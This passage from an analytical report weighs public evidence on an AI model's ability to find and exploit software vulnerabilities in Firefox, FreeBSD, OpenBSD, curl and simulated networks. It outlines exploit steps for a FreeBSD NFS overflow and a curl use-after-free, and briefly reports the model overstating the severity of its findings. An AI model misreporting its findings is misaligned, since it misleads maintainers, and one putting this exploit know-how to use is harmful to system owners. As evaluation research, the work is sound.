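Maintainers seem to have been stricter still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the findings in Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, and didn't state how many findings had both ratings. Maintainers may prefer to see their own bugs as minor, but they know how people use their code, and a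 memory error in a function that no attacker can reach is not a serious problem.

Anthropic's "thousands" was therefore a projection from a small sample, though the announcement presented it as a count. The projection was reasonable. By late May people had confirmed more than a thousand serious flaws, and at the lower confirmation rate the 6,202 would still yield nearly 3,900. But the model had kept searching after 7 April, so these figures can't show how many real flaws it had found by then.

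### The Firefox exploits

Anthropic compared how often two of its models could turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites, into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

In the formal version of this test, Anthropic gave the model 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, with five attempts starting from each, or 250 in all. The model had to pick a promising crash and develop it into an exploit that could copy a secret file. It didn't have to discover the flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox 148. It succeeded in 181 attempts, or 72.4%.

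Anthropic noticed that almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, even when the model started from a different crash. It reran the test without those two bugs. The results below come from *Section 3*, an outside summary of the system card's chapter on hacking.

| Result for Mythos Preview | All crashes | Without the two bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Full exploit | 72.4% | 4.4% |
| Full exploit or partial control | 84.0% | 85.2% |

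Critics who cited a fall in the rate of full exploits from 72.4% to about 4% had the figures right. Most of the 181 exploits used the same two bugs. If Mozilla had fixed those bugs earlier, the model would have produced a full exploit in about 11 of 250 attempts.

Without the two bugs, Mythos Preview still gained full or partial control in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview used four different bugs to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 used only one, unreliably. An attacker also needs only one good bug, and picking it out of a long list is a large part of the job. The 72.4% is best read as Mythos Preview's reliability when the list contains an easy bug.

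The missing protections matter more for what an attacker could do. The model attacked the JavaScript engine in a test program that imitated part of Firefox but lacked the browser's process sandbox and other layers of defence. In the real browser, an attacker who takes over the process running a website's code is still confined to the sandbox and needs another exploit to get out. Carlini and colleagues disclosed the missing protections in a footnote, but elsewhere in the post they wrote that all the exploits they discussed had worked on "the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled", which can't be true of the Firefox test.

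The researchers also claimed to have exploits that did escape a browser's sandbox. One chained four vulnerabilities, and another could give an attacker access to the core of a visitor's operating system through a web page. These claims are much more alarming than the Firefox test, but none of the flaws had been fixed, so the researchers published only hashes. The model built the initial exploits alone, and the researchers then "worked with Mythos Preview" to make at least some of them more severe.

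### What $20,000 bought in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, and people often use it for firewalls. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in how OpenBSD handles TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to exchange data reliably.

A computer receiving data over TCP can report to the sender which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could supply a start about two billion positions away from the real data, far enough to make the calculation overflow. OpenBSD would then treat that start as both below the gap and above everything received so far. It would delete the only gap in the list, try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crash.

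An attacker could use this to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers TCP connections, as often as they liked. That could bring down a company's network if its firewall ran OpenBSD. It would not let the attacker take control of the machine or read its data.

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, objected that Anthropic had spent about $20,000 to find this one bug. According to the technical post, however, Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 in total on about a thousand runs of their scaffold on OpenBSD, which also produced "several dozen more findings". If that means 40, each cost about $500 in computing, not counting the salaries of Anthropic's researchers or the time people spent checking the results.

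Hutchins's objection still has some merit. Anthropic described only the crash and called it the most critical flaw in the batch, so the other findings were less important, and some may have been of little interest. Saying that the model found a 27-year-old flaw for $50 would be the opposite mistake. The successful run cost less than that, but as Carlini and colleagues pointed out, nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed.

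The FFmpeg flaw that the company cited was also less dangerous than its age suggested. It had gone unnoticed for 16 years before Mythos Preview found it, although automated tests had executed the faulty line five million times. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit and didn't consider it critical.

### The FreeBSD break-in

The strongest public evidence is a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, publicly listed as CVE-2026-4747. Anyone on the internet could use it to take complete control of a machine running NFS, a file-sharing service, without a password. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model found and exploited the flaw without human help after the initial request.

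The vulnerable function copies data from an incoming message into a space with 96 bytes of room but accepts up to 400 bytes. As many as 304 bytes can spill into neighbouring memory, where they can change what the system does next. The exploit then had several obstacles to get past:

- The server only accepts messages that carry a valid identifier, which depends on the machine's ID and when it started. The model found another request that reveals both, near enough to guess the rest.
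- Only 200 bytes of the overflow were usable, and the attack needed more than 1,000. The model divided it among six messages, the last of which triggered the attack.
- The attack had to leave lasting access. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in as root, the account with full control.

This is real exploit development on a real system, but two features of FreeBSD made it easier than usual. Operating systems often place a marker value next to an array in memory to detect overflows. FreeBSD's settings added one only to functions with arrays of characters, so this function, which used an array of integers, had none. FreeBSD also loads its core at a predictable address, so the model didn't need another flaw to locate the core's code. Carlini and colleagues explained all this and called the bug unusually exploitable.

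They also noted that an outside research company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw with human guidance. For this bug, the new model's advantage was that it didn't need an expert to guide it. That still matters for attackers who have no expert. Anthropic claimed that some of its engineers without security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning, but it didn't say how many had tried.

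The Linux results were more mixed. The model found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. It did write nearly a dozen exploits that chained flaws together to give an ordinary user full control, but an attacker would need some access to the machine before using them. The phrase "every major operating system" thus covers flaws of very different seriousness, from those that allow a remote takeover to those that an attacker can exploit only with an account.

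### AISLE's test with small models

Soon after the announcement, AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, tested whether much smaller models could do the same analysis. It took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, including the one in FreeBSD, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small models that anyone can download. The models recognised much of what was wrong. Like XBOW, AISLE benefits if customers think the system around a model matters more than the model.

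The small models recognised bugs that someone else had already found, in passages chosen for them. Some people who repeated the result claimed that these models had found the same bugs as Mythos Preview, but finding a bug is much harder than recognising one in a chosen passage. A model that sees only the faulty function doesn't have to decide which of thousands of files to read or work out how a value from one file gets into another. The question itself is also a hint, because people rarely ask whether a short piece of code is vulnerable unless they suspect that it is.

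False positives make the difference larger. A model that flags 90% of flawed passages and 5% of sound ones would look excellent when tested on a handful of flawed passages. In a codebase of 10,000 passages, ten of them flawed, it would find nine of the flaws and report about 500 problems that don't exist. Someone would have to check around 57 reports for each real flaw. A test that uses only flawed passages can't reveal this, because a model that calls everything vulnerable would get a perfect score.

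However, Anthropic's method also narrowed the search. Mythos Preview first ranked the files, and each copy then started with a single file. A similar scaffold could direct a small model to the same places, so AISLE's test suggests that part of the discovery work doesn't need the most capable model. Anthropic partly agreed. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6, which was already on sale, had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, and they urged defenders to start using such models immediately.

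AISLE did not test whether the small models could write working exploits. Anthropic's main concern in internal testing had been Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those into complete attacks, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). A model that can identify the overflow in FreeBSD may still be unable to work out how to fit 1,000 bytes of attack into messages with room for 200. AISLE's result is a good objection to the idea that only Mythos Preview could have noticed these bugs, but it has little bearing on Anthropic's larger claim about exploits.

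### Was the launch a publicity stunt?

Like Schneier, critics quoted by Mashable described the launch as publicity. So did Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the flyingpenguin blog. He asked why Anthropic didn't attach a fix to each report, and his answer, quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), was "It looks like pressure to pay for protection."

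This criticism has some merit. Anthropic announced a danger and a programme for dealing with it on the same day, and participants would eventually pay for the model. It also named some of the world's largest companies as partners, which is good advertising. But it was giving away a lot of usage first, and many of the flaws were in free software whose maintainers were unlikely to become large customers.

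Ottenheimer's question about fixes is a good one whatever Anthropic's motives were. Carlini and colleagues recommended using models to draft patches, and Anthropic later reported that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A drafted patch might have helped, though a maintainer would still have to check that it fixed the flaw and broke nothing else. Heelan's experience with o3 shows how easily a plausible fix can be wrong, since he had made that mistake himself.

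Schneier thought holding the model back showed that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A company that only wanted attention could have published the same claims and sold access to everyone. Thomas Ptacek and Phil Venables, formerly Google Cloud's security chief, also accepted that the advance was real. Ptacek had warned earlier in the year against betting that language models would fail at this work. The UK's AISI ran its own tests of the model and called it "a step up over previous frontier models".

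People continued to argue about whether the danger justified holding the model back. Epoch AI noted the common objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and was released without causing a catastrophe. That is some evidence that a wider release of Mythos Preview would not have been catastrophic. It is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview's abilities, because attackers need time to adopt new tools and GPT-5.5 also had safeguards.

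Anthropic responded to complaints about missing evidence by saying it couldn't describe flaws until maintainers had fixed them. Even a fix can help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was and many people are slow to install updates. Anthropic tested this by giving Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and successfully attacked more than half of them. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

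This is a good reason to keep the details of a bug secret, but it doesn't apply to the overall rate of false positives or the method of choosing the 198 reports, which Anthropic also left out. Publishing them would have made the claim of thousands of bugs much easier to judge without helping an attacker.

### Did Anthropic report on the fixes?

Anthropic promised in April to report within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and which flaws had been fixed. It published an update on 22 May, along with a public dashboard and the ledger of findings. It doesn't appear to have published a separate report in July, so the May update probably has to count as the promised one. According to Garrity, Anthropic then left the ledger unchanged until late summer.

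The update showed that finding bugs had become much faster than fixing them. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of 75 that they had fixed. Schneier was pleased about the discoveries but found the low number of fixes strange. "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand," he wrote in June. He also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of providing details.

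Anthropic had offered three explanations: many maintainers had received their reports only recently, some fix flaws without announcing it, and volunteers were already struggling with many AI-generated bug reports. Later figures help to test these explanations. A mailing-list post preserves the dashboard's first figures (Openwall, 2026), and the dashboard itself has newer ones (Anthropic, 2026). These figures cover flaws of every severity.

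| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

The November figures include findings by other Claude models, so they don't measure Mythos Preview alone. They do show that the low number of fixes wasn't mainly due to the reports being recent. By November, maintainers had known for more than five months about the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 known fixes were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. Some of the rest may be false positives, flaws that maintainers don't consider worth fixing, or flaws whose fixes Anthropic missed. Many are probably real flaws that nobody has had time to fix.

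Reviewers were also confirming flaws faster than Anthropic was reporting them. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% to be real, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of those confirmed flaws through this process. It had sent most of its reports directly, without outside review. In April it had said that people would validate every report before it went out and that it would announce any change. It did disclose the change, and in May it explained that some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Those maintainers now had to do the sorting that Anthropic had originally planned to do for them.

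Garrity questioned the high rate of real flaws because the ledger listed more findings as withdrawn or duplicate (247) than as fixed (202). The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because the 247 made up 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries at the time, about what one would expect if 91% of the findings were real. Rejections also accumulate before fixes, since maintainers can reject a bad report in an afternoon but may take months to fix a flaw. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixed flaws when its ledger showed only 202, which is harder to explain.

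By November, outsiders could at least examine some of the bugs. Anthropic had published details of flaws in software including OpenSSL, PostgreSQL, the Linux kernel and the web server nginx, with CVE numbers that readers can use to find the maintainers' own records. One entry describes a flaw in Firecracker, which cloud companies use to keep customers' virtual machines apart. It closely resembles a bug that Carlini and colleagues had described in April without naming the program, offering only a hash as evidence. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, and of other projects had also published their own accounts of what the model found.

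## What users of Mythos Preview found in their own software

Daniel Stenberg has led the development of curl, a free data transfer tool and code library, for almost thirty years. He estimates that it has 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Few people had read more AI-written bug reports. He had complained for years about "AI slop", reports of flaws that chatbots had made up, and the project stopped paying rewards for bug reports. He had also credited AI tools that found real flaws. By spring 2026 he was complaining that accurate reports were arriving faster than his team could handle.

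The Linux Foundation offered Stenberg access to Mythos Preview, but after delays, someone who already had access scanned curl for him. The report he received on 6 May covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), he wrote that his team spent several hours reviewing the five and found one real vulnerability, of low severity. Three others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and he called the last "just a bug". The report also listed about twenty bugs that it didn't present as vulnerabilities, and few of these were false positives.

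Epoch AI counted four false positives and Stenberg counted three, because only Epoch AI included an ordinary bug. Both counts are defensible, since the bug wasn't a vulnerability but the maintainers still wanted to fix it.

Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than earlier AI tools had. He said it might still be slightly better, and perhaps much better on other software. But in the same post he wrote that AI tools were far better than traditional code analysers, and that projects that didn't use them were leaving flaws for attackers to find.

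### How much was left to find in curl?

AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had all scanned curl before Mythos Preview did. Their findings had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Mythos Preview could therefore find only what these tools had missed.

If a program has 100 bugs and two tools each find any given bug 80% of the time, the first tool used will find about 80 bugs and the second will find about 16 of the remaining 20. Comparing those totals would make the second tool look five times worse, even though the two are equally good. Stenberg similarly noted that the first tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones. Most software has also never had as much scrutiny as curl, so the curl result is weak evidence of what the model would find in an ordinary company's code.

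But curl still had many flaws. Epoch AI suggested on 11 June that earlier tools had already found every flaw in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. Two weeks later, Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, reported that the project had fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release. AISLE (2026) had found six of them and wrote that Stenberg's post had "unleashed a wave of research". The 25-year-old bug was in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it, and many of the others probably were too.

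The low count in May therefore partly reflected the limits of that one scan. Stenberg didn't say how much computing power the scan used, and a longer search or a different prompt might have found more. AISLE's six CVEs don't show that its system is better than Mythos Preview, since its engineers had been working on curl for about a year.

Anthropic later found something much more serious in curl. On 15 September one of its researchers, Luna Tong, reported a flaw that she had found with the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, explains how it worked:

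1. A user uploads a file to a malicious server, which pauses the upload and then cancels it.
2. curl closes the transfer but keeps a pointer to the memory that described it.
3. The application frees that memory, and curl then stores new data from the server in the same place.
4. curl follows the old pointer, treats the server's data as its own instructions, and can end up running the attacker's code.

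Stenberg rated the flaw "high", a rating his project had given only twice since 2021. He didn't rate it "critical" because an attack would need an upload of roughly the right size and a specific memory layout, and would most likely only crash the program. The Mythos Preview report in May had listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities, so the scan missed this flaw if it already existed. Stenberg didn't know which model the OSS Scanner used, so the discovery isn't clear evidence for Mythos Preview, but it makes his verdict in May look less final.

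### Firefox and the Glasswing partners

By contrast, Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's engineers had worked with Anthropic since February, when Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148.

Both the model and Mozilla's methods changed as the count rose about twelvefold, from 22 to 271. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), its engineers built their own scaffold after fixing the first bugs. It worked much like Anthropic's, with one file per agent and a test case for each suspected bug. Even with Opus 4.6, this system found what Mozilla called an impressive number of unknown vulnerabilities. Mozilla credited both the better models and its own better methods, but didn't estimate how much each contributed.

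Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview had found 271 that were fixed in a single release, and outsiders had reported 41. The remaining 111 were split roughly evenly between Mythos Preview bugs fixed in other releases, bugs found by other models, and bugs found by older methods. In total, Mythos Preview found about 308 of the 423, or nearly three quarters.

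Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs "high" severity, 80 "moderate" and 11 "low". It gives a bug a high rating when the bug causes a dangerous kind of crash, without building an exploit to see whether an attacker could use it. Most such bugs would also leave an attacker confined to the browser's sandbox. In one odd bug that Mozilla published, a web page could contain a table cell that stretches to the bottom of the table, and then add more than 65,535 rows, the largest number Firefox could store for the count. Automated testing had missed this bug for years.

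Mozilla also described what the model failed to do. People had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with shared templates for JavaScript objects, and Mozilla had responded by locking those templates. Mozilla saw in its logs that the model had tried this route many times and failed. It thought the model was as capable as the best human researchers, but hadn't seen it find anything they couldn't have found.

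Cloudflare, which runs a large network that protects and speeds up websites, tested the model on more than fifty of its own code repositories. *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (Cloudflare, 2026) gives no count of bugs, but it does compare the model with other leading models run in the same scaffold. The other models found "a fair number" of the same bugs but were much worse at combining several minor flaws into one working attack. They would often describe an interesting bug well and then stop. This supports Stenberg's view that other models could already find many of these bugs, but it also suggests that a test like his would miss the main improvement.

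Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, reported the most dramatic figures after Mozilla's. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) says the company found 75 flaws in its products in about a month, and Digital Today puts its usual monthly number at 5 to 10. The company published the flaws as 26 CVEs, compared with about five in a normal month, according to Cybersecurity Dive. However, it had also used Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and scanned more than 130 products, so the figures don't show how much Mythos Preview contributed. flyingpenguin claimed that the company's public list of advisories contradicted its account.

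An earlier claim from Palo Alto Networks was harder to test. Its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* said that AI had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but did not specify whose testing that meant or how many people did it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) was even vaguer. According to Epoch AI, AWS said that the model was better than its predecessors and had helped it "identify additional opportunities" to strengthen well-tested code.

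All these organizations depended on Anthropic for access. AWS and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Project Glasswing, Cloudflare joined by invitation, and Mozilla had a separate collaboration that predated the announcement. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare also sell protection against the attacks they warn about. Mozilla's account is the most useful because Mozilla published a dozen of the bug reports, which other engineers can read. Stenberg also got his scan free through an Anthropic programme, but he still called the launch a marketing stunt.

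### XBOW's comparison with Opus 4.6

XBOW, the company that had got strong results from GPT-5 in 2025, also tested Mythos Preview at Anthropic's invitation. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a benchmark of open-source web applications, each frozen at a version with a known vulnerability. A model could take up to 80 actions, such as running a script, and passed only if it produced a working exploit.

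Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. Because these percentages measure misses, they can make a modest gain sound bigger than it is. If Opus 4.6 had missed 40 of 100 vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview would have missed about 23, finding about 77 instead of 60. If Opus 4.6 had missed only 10, Mythos Preview would have found about four more.

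Ziegler was most impressed by how well the model read code. He thought it was good, but less outstanding, at proving that a flaw could be exploited. This seems to conflict with Cloudflare's account, though the tasks were different. Cloudflare's engineers gave the model their own source code and a place to compile and run test programs. XBOW attacks running websites, where a flaw may come from the site's configuration and not be visible in the code. Taking away access to the live site hurt the model's results more than taking away the source code, even though every vulnerability in the benchmark was visible in the code. This finding is convenient for XBOW, which sells live testing, but it is also plausible.

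The model's judgement was mixed, and it tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings. When XBOW asked whether borderline scripts were safe to run on a customer's site, Mythos Preview answered correctly 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. Ziegler thought Mythos Preview followed the letter of the rules too closely and missed their purpose.

Cost changed the ranking again. Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model. When Ziegler compared models by estimated running cost, it was no longer the best on XBOW's benchmarks, and he wrote that running GPT-5.5 for longer was often the better choice. (SecurityWeek reported that GPT-5.5 won on a fixed budget of tokens, but Ziegler's point was about money. Token for token, he found Mythos Preview more precise than anything before it.)

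Suppose, as a made-up example, that an expensive model finds a particular flaw in 40% of its runs, and a model at a fifth of the price finds it in 12%. For the price of one expensive run, a customer can buy five cheap ones. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%, which is higher than the expensive model's 40%. But if the flaw is too hard for the cheaper model, its chance is close to zero on every run, and extra attempts waste money.

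### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI tried to settle the question by collecting all the public evidence. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, which puts models on a common scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. It then compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had in April 2026, was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

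This goes against the common objection that GPT-5.5 was just as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found two reasons for this belief. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Glasswing participants received in April. Many of the benchmarks were also too easy. If two models would score 99% and 96% on a perfectly fair test, a few badly written questions are enough to hide the difference. The gap became clear on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

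The index depends on some judgement calls. For example, ExploitGym's builders estimated that only 60–70% of its flaws could give an attacker control of a program, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score and checked that its results didn't depend much on this choice. A bigger limitation is that most of the benchmarks measure exploit writing, and some of the largest gains came from a test that Anthropic built. The intervals for the two models also overlap. Still, the index is good evidence that Mythos Preview was a real advance in writing exploits, the skill that the curl scan tested least.

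Anthropic released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, two days before Epoch AI published its analysis. The improvement was small by comparison. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios built by the security firm Irregular, Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. Anthropic described the new model's exploit skills as only modestly better than Mythos Preview's.

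### Why did the number of CVEs rise?

Epoch AI had no comparable benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it counted the publicly recorded high- and critical-severity CVEs of 21 organizations that had used Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above the 2025 monthly average in April and 262% above it in May.

These organizations were also searching much harder. Glasswing gave them usage credits, and OpenAI had a programme of its own. The number of flaws found is the amount spent on searching times the number found per dollar, and the CVE records show only the total. If spending stayed the same, the organizations found 3.6 times as many flaws per dollar in May. If it tripled, they found only about 1.2 times as many per dollar. If it rose fivefold, they found fewer per dollar than before, and the whole increase came from searching more.

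CVEs are also an inconsistent unit. Mozilla put 316 internally found Firefox bugs into three CVEs, while Palo Alto Networks used 26 for its 75 flaws. A company can greatly raise or lower its count by grouping bugs differently. Epoch AI acknowledged the problem of spending and concluded, probably rightly, that it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

A proper comparison would use programs that neither model had scanned before, because otherwise the model that goes second is at a disadvantage, as happened with curl. Both models would need the same scaffold, the same budget, and several runs. Reviewers who didn't know which model had written a report would check the findings, and the budget would include their time. Repeating the test at different budgets would also help, since a cheap model might win at $1,000 and fall behind at $100,000.

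Nobody in these cases published such a test. Cloudflare came close when it ran several models in the same scaffold, but it gave no figures. Anthropic's April crash comparison gave each model the same number of attempts, which isn't the same as an equal budget when one model costs five times as much. XBOW compared costs, but on websites with already known vulnerabilities.

### Checking and fixing the flaws

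Many practitioners cared less about which model found the most bugs than about who would deal with them. Someone has to check each report, decide how urgent it is, write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything, and get users to install it. Tenable, another Glasswing participant, reports in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that 11 of its experts spent more than 500 hours testing the model in one month. Tenable warned that more findings don't automatically mean more risk.

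Suppose a project receives 100 reports, each report takes two hours to check, and each real flaw takes another eight hours to fix and announce.

| Share of reports that are real | Hours checking | Hours fixing | Total hours | Hours per fixed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 80 | 280 | 28 |
| 50% | 200 | 400 | 600 | 12 |
| 90% | 200 | 720 | 920 | about 10 |

When many reports are false positives, maintainers waste most of their work checking them. A better model greatly reduces the work per fix, but the total work more than triples because the project now has 90 real flaws to repair. This is roughly what happened to curl. In his *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg wrote that reports were much better than ever and were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day. He was working longer hours than ever, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about how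 much he worked.

In July the curl maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg wrote on his blog that this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but large numbers of reports kept coming afterward. On 26 October the project began asking people to report minor vulnerabilities in public so that volunteers could help with them. Stenberg admitted that this gives attackers more time to use a flaw before users get the fix, but he saw no other way to cope.

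On 5 November Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg had agreed to the scans, and he submitted the reports to his team over several days to avoid overwhelming them. The team confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and the patch proposed in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it described.

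Of the scanner's 45 reports, 40 did not describe vulnerabilities, a false positive rate of 89%, but only four, or 9%, did not describe bugs at all. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily, though his team had also recently become stricter about what counted as a vulnerability. Developers who publish a false positive rate should say whether it refers to vulnerabilities or to all bugs, because a maintainer still loses time by rushing to fix an "urgent" flaw that turns out to be a minor bug.

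Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws might be that it produced fewer false positives and ranked flaws better. Cloudflare's experience supports the claim about false positives, since reports with a working demonstration took less time to check. The evidence for better ranking is weaker. XBOW found that the model overstated the importance of its findings, and in the curl scan only one of the five vulnerabilities it reported was real.

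Money and staff explain much of the difference between Mozilla's optimism and Stenberg's exhaustion. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and it still took months of long days. Stenberg has a small team, and companies that use curl for free didn't rush to buy support contracts even when he announced the July pause.

Even well-staffed companies can't fix flaws as fast as a model finds them. Cloudflare had heard from security teams that wanted to install every fix within two hours of a flaw's publication, which it said is impossible if testing takes a day. Its own engineers let the model write some patches, and a few patches fixed the original flaw but quietly broke something else. Cloudflare recommended designing software so that an attacker who exploits one flaw can't get much further. This kind of design had also stopped the model in Firefox.

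## Simulated networks without defenders

Mozilla, Cloudflare and Stenberg tested Mythos Preview on their own source code. Breaking into a company's network and stealing data takes many more steps, and any of them can alert a defender. AISI tested the model on this kind of attack in April 2026, using its simulated corporate network "The Last Ones". Believers and sceptics both quoted the result, and the main objection was that nobody was defending the network.

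AISI had known about this problem for some time. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's plans, Ghanem (2025) described CTF exercises as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defensive monitoring. AISI therefore set out to build ranges with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools. It hired practitioners from the security firm SpecterOps, whose *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking the firm for designing and building the ranges. The Last Ones still lacked defensive tools.

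### How The Last Ones works

The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to reach the company's database. AISI groups the steps into nine milestones and estimates that they would take a person 20 hours. Besides the usual reconnaissance and password theft, the model has to do some reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI used a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and running commands, and gave it the hacking tools of Kali Linux. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, which is more than a model can process at once, so the software condensed the earlier parts of the record during the run.

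AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Finished runs | Plausible range for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
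| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, April test | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The last column gives exact 95% confidence intervals, which are very wide because they are based on only ten runs. For three successes in ten, a model whose true success rate was at the lower end of the interval would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times, and one at the upper end would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or fewer times. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and finished nine of twenty runs between them, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three runs about 37% of the time.

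The rise from three to six is therefore weak evidence of improvement. A better sign is that the newer version finished AISI's other range, an industrial simulation called "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the office part of that network before reaching the industrial equipment.

Counting only finished runs is also a harsh measure, because a run that misses any of the nine milestones doesn't count. A modest gain in reliability can therefore double the number of complete attacks. If the milestones were equally hard and independent, a model that finished 30% of its runs would pass each milestone about 87% of the time, and one that finished 60% would pass each about 94% of the time.

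The intervals account only for random variation between runs on this one network. They don't show how the model would do on a different network, let alone one with a security team. AISI claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" systems once someone had given it access. It drew no conclusion about well-defended systems, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

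### What the press made of the scores

Journalists drew very different conclusions from these results. In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, an article for the Scottish technology publication DIGIT, Quinn wrote that the question was still unsettled and that the model fell short of the doomsday scenario Anthropic had implied. He stressed that it had finished only three runs. He also thought its failure on Cooling Tower suggested that it lacked some of the skills needed for complex networks. That inference looked less convincing a month later, when the newer version succeeded.

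In May, The Decoder published an article headlined *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. "All" referred to two undefended ranges, and the model had failed 7 of its 10 attempts at one of them. The article did mention that AISI was building harder tests with active defences and that Anthropic's partners had the newer version.

Logan Graham of Anthropic said, "Within a year, Mythos will probably look quite dumb", and argued that people should prepare for other companies to release openly available models that were just as good. His argument depends more on the trend than on whether one model finished three runs or six.

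### Counting one success in sixteen attempts

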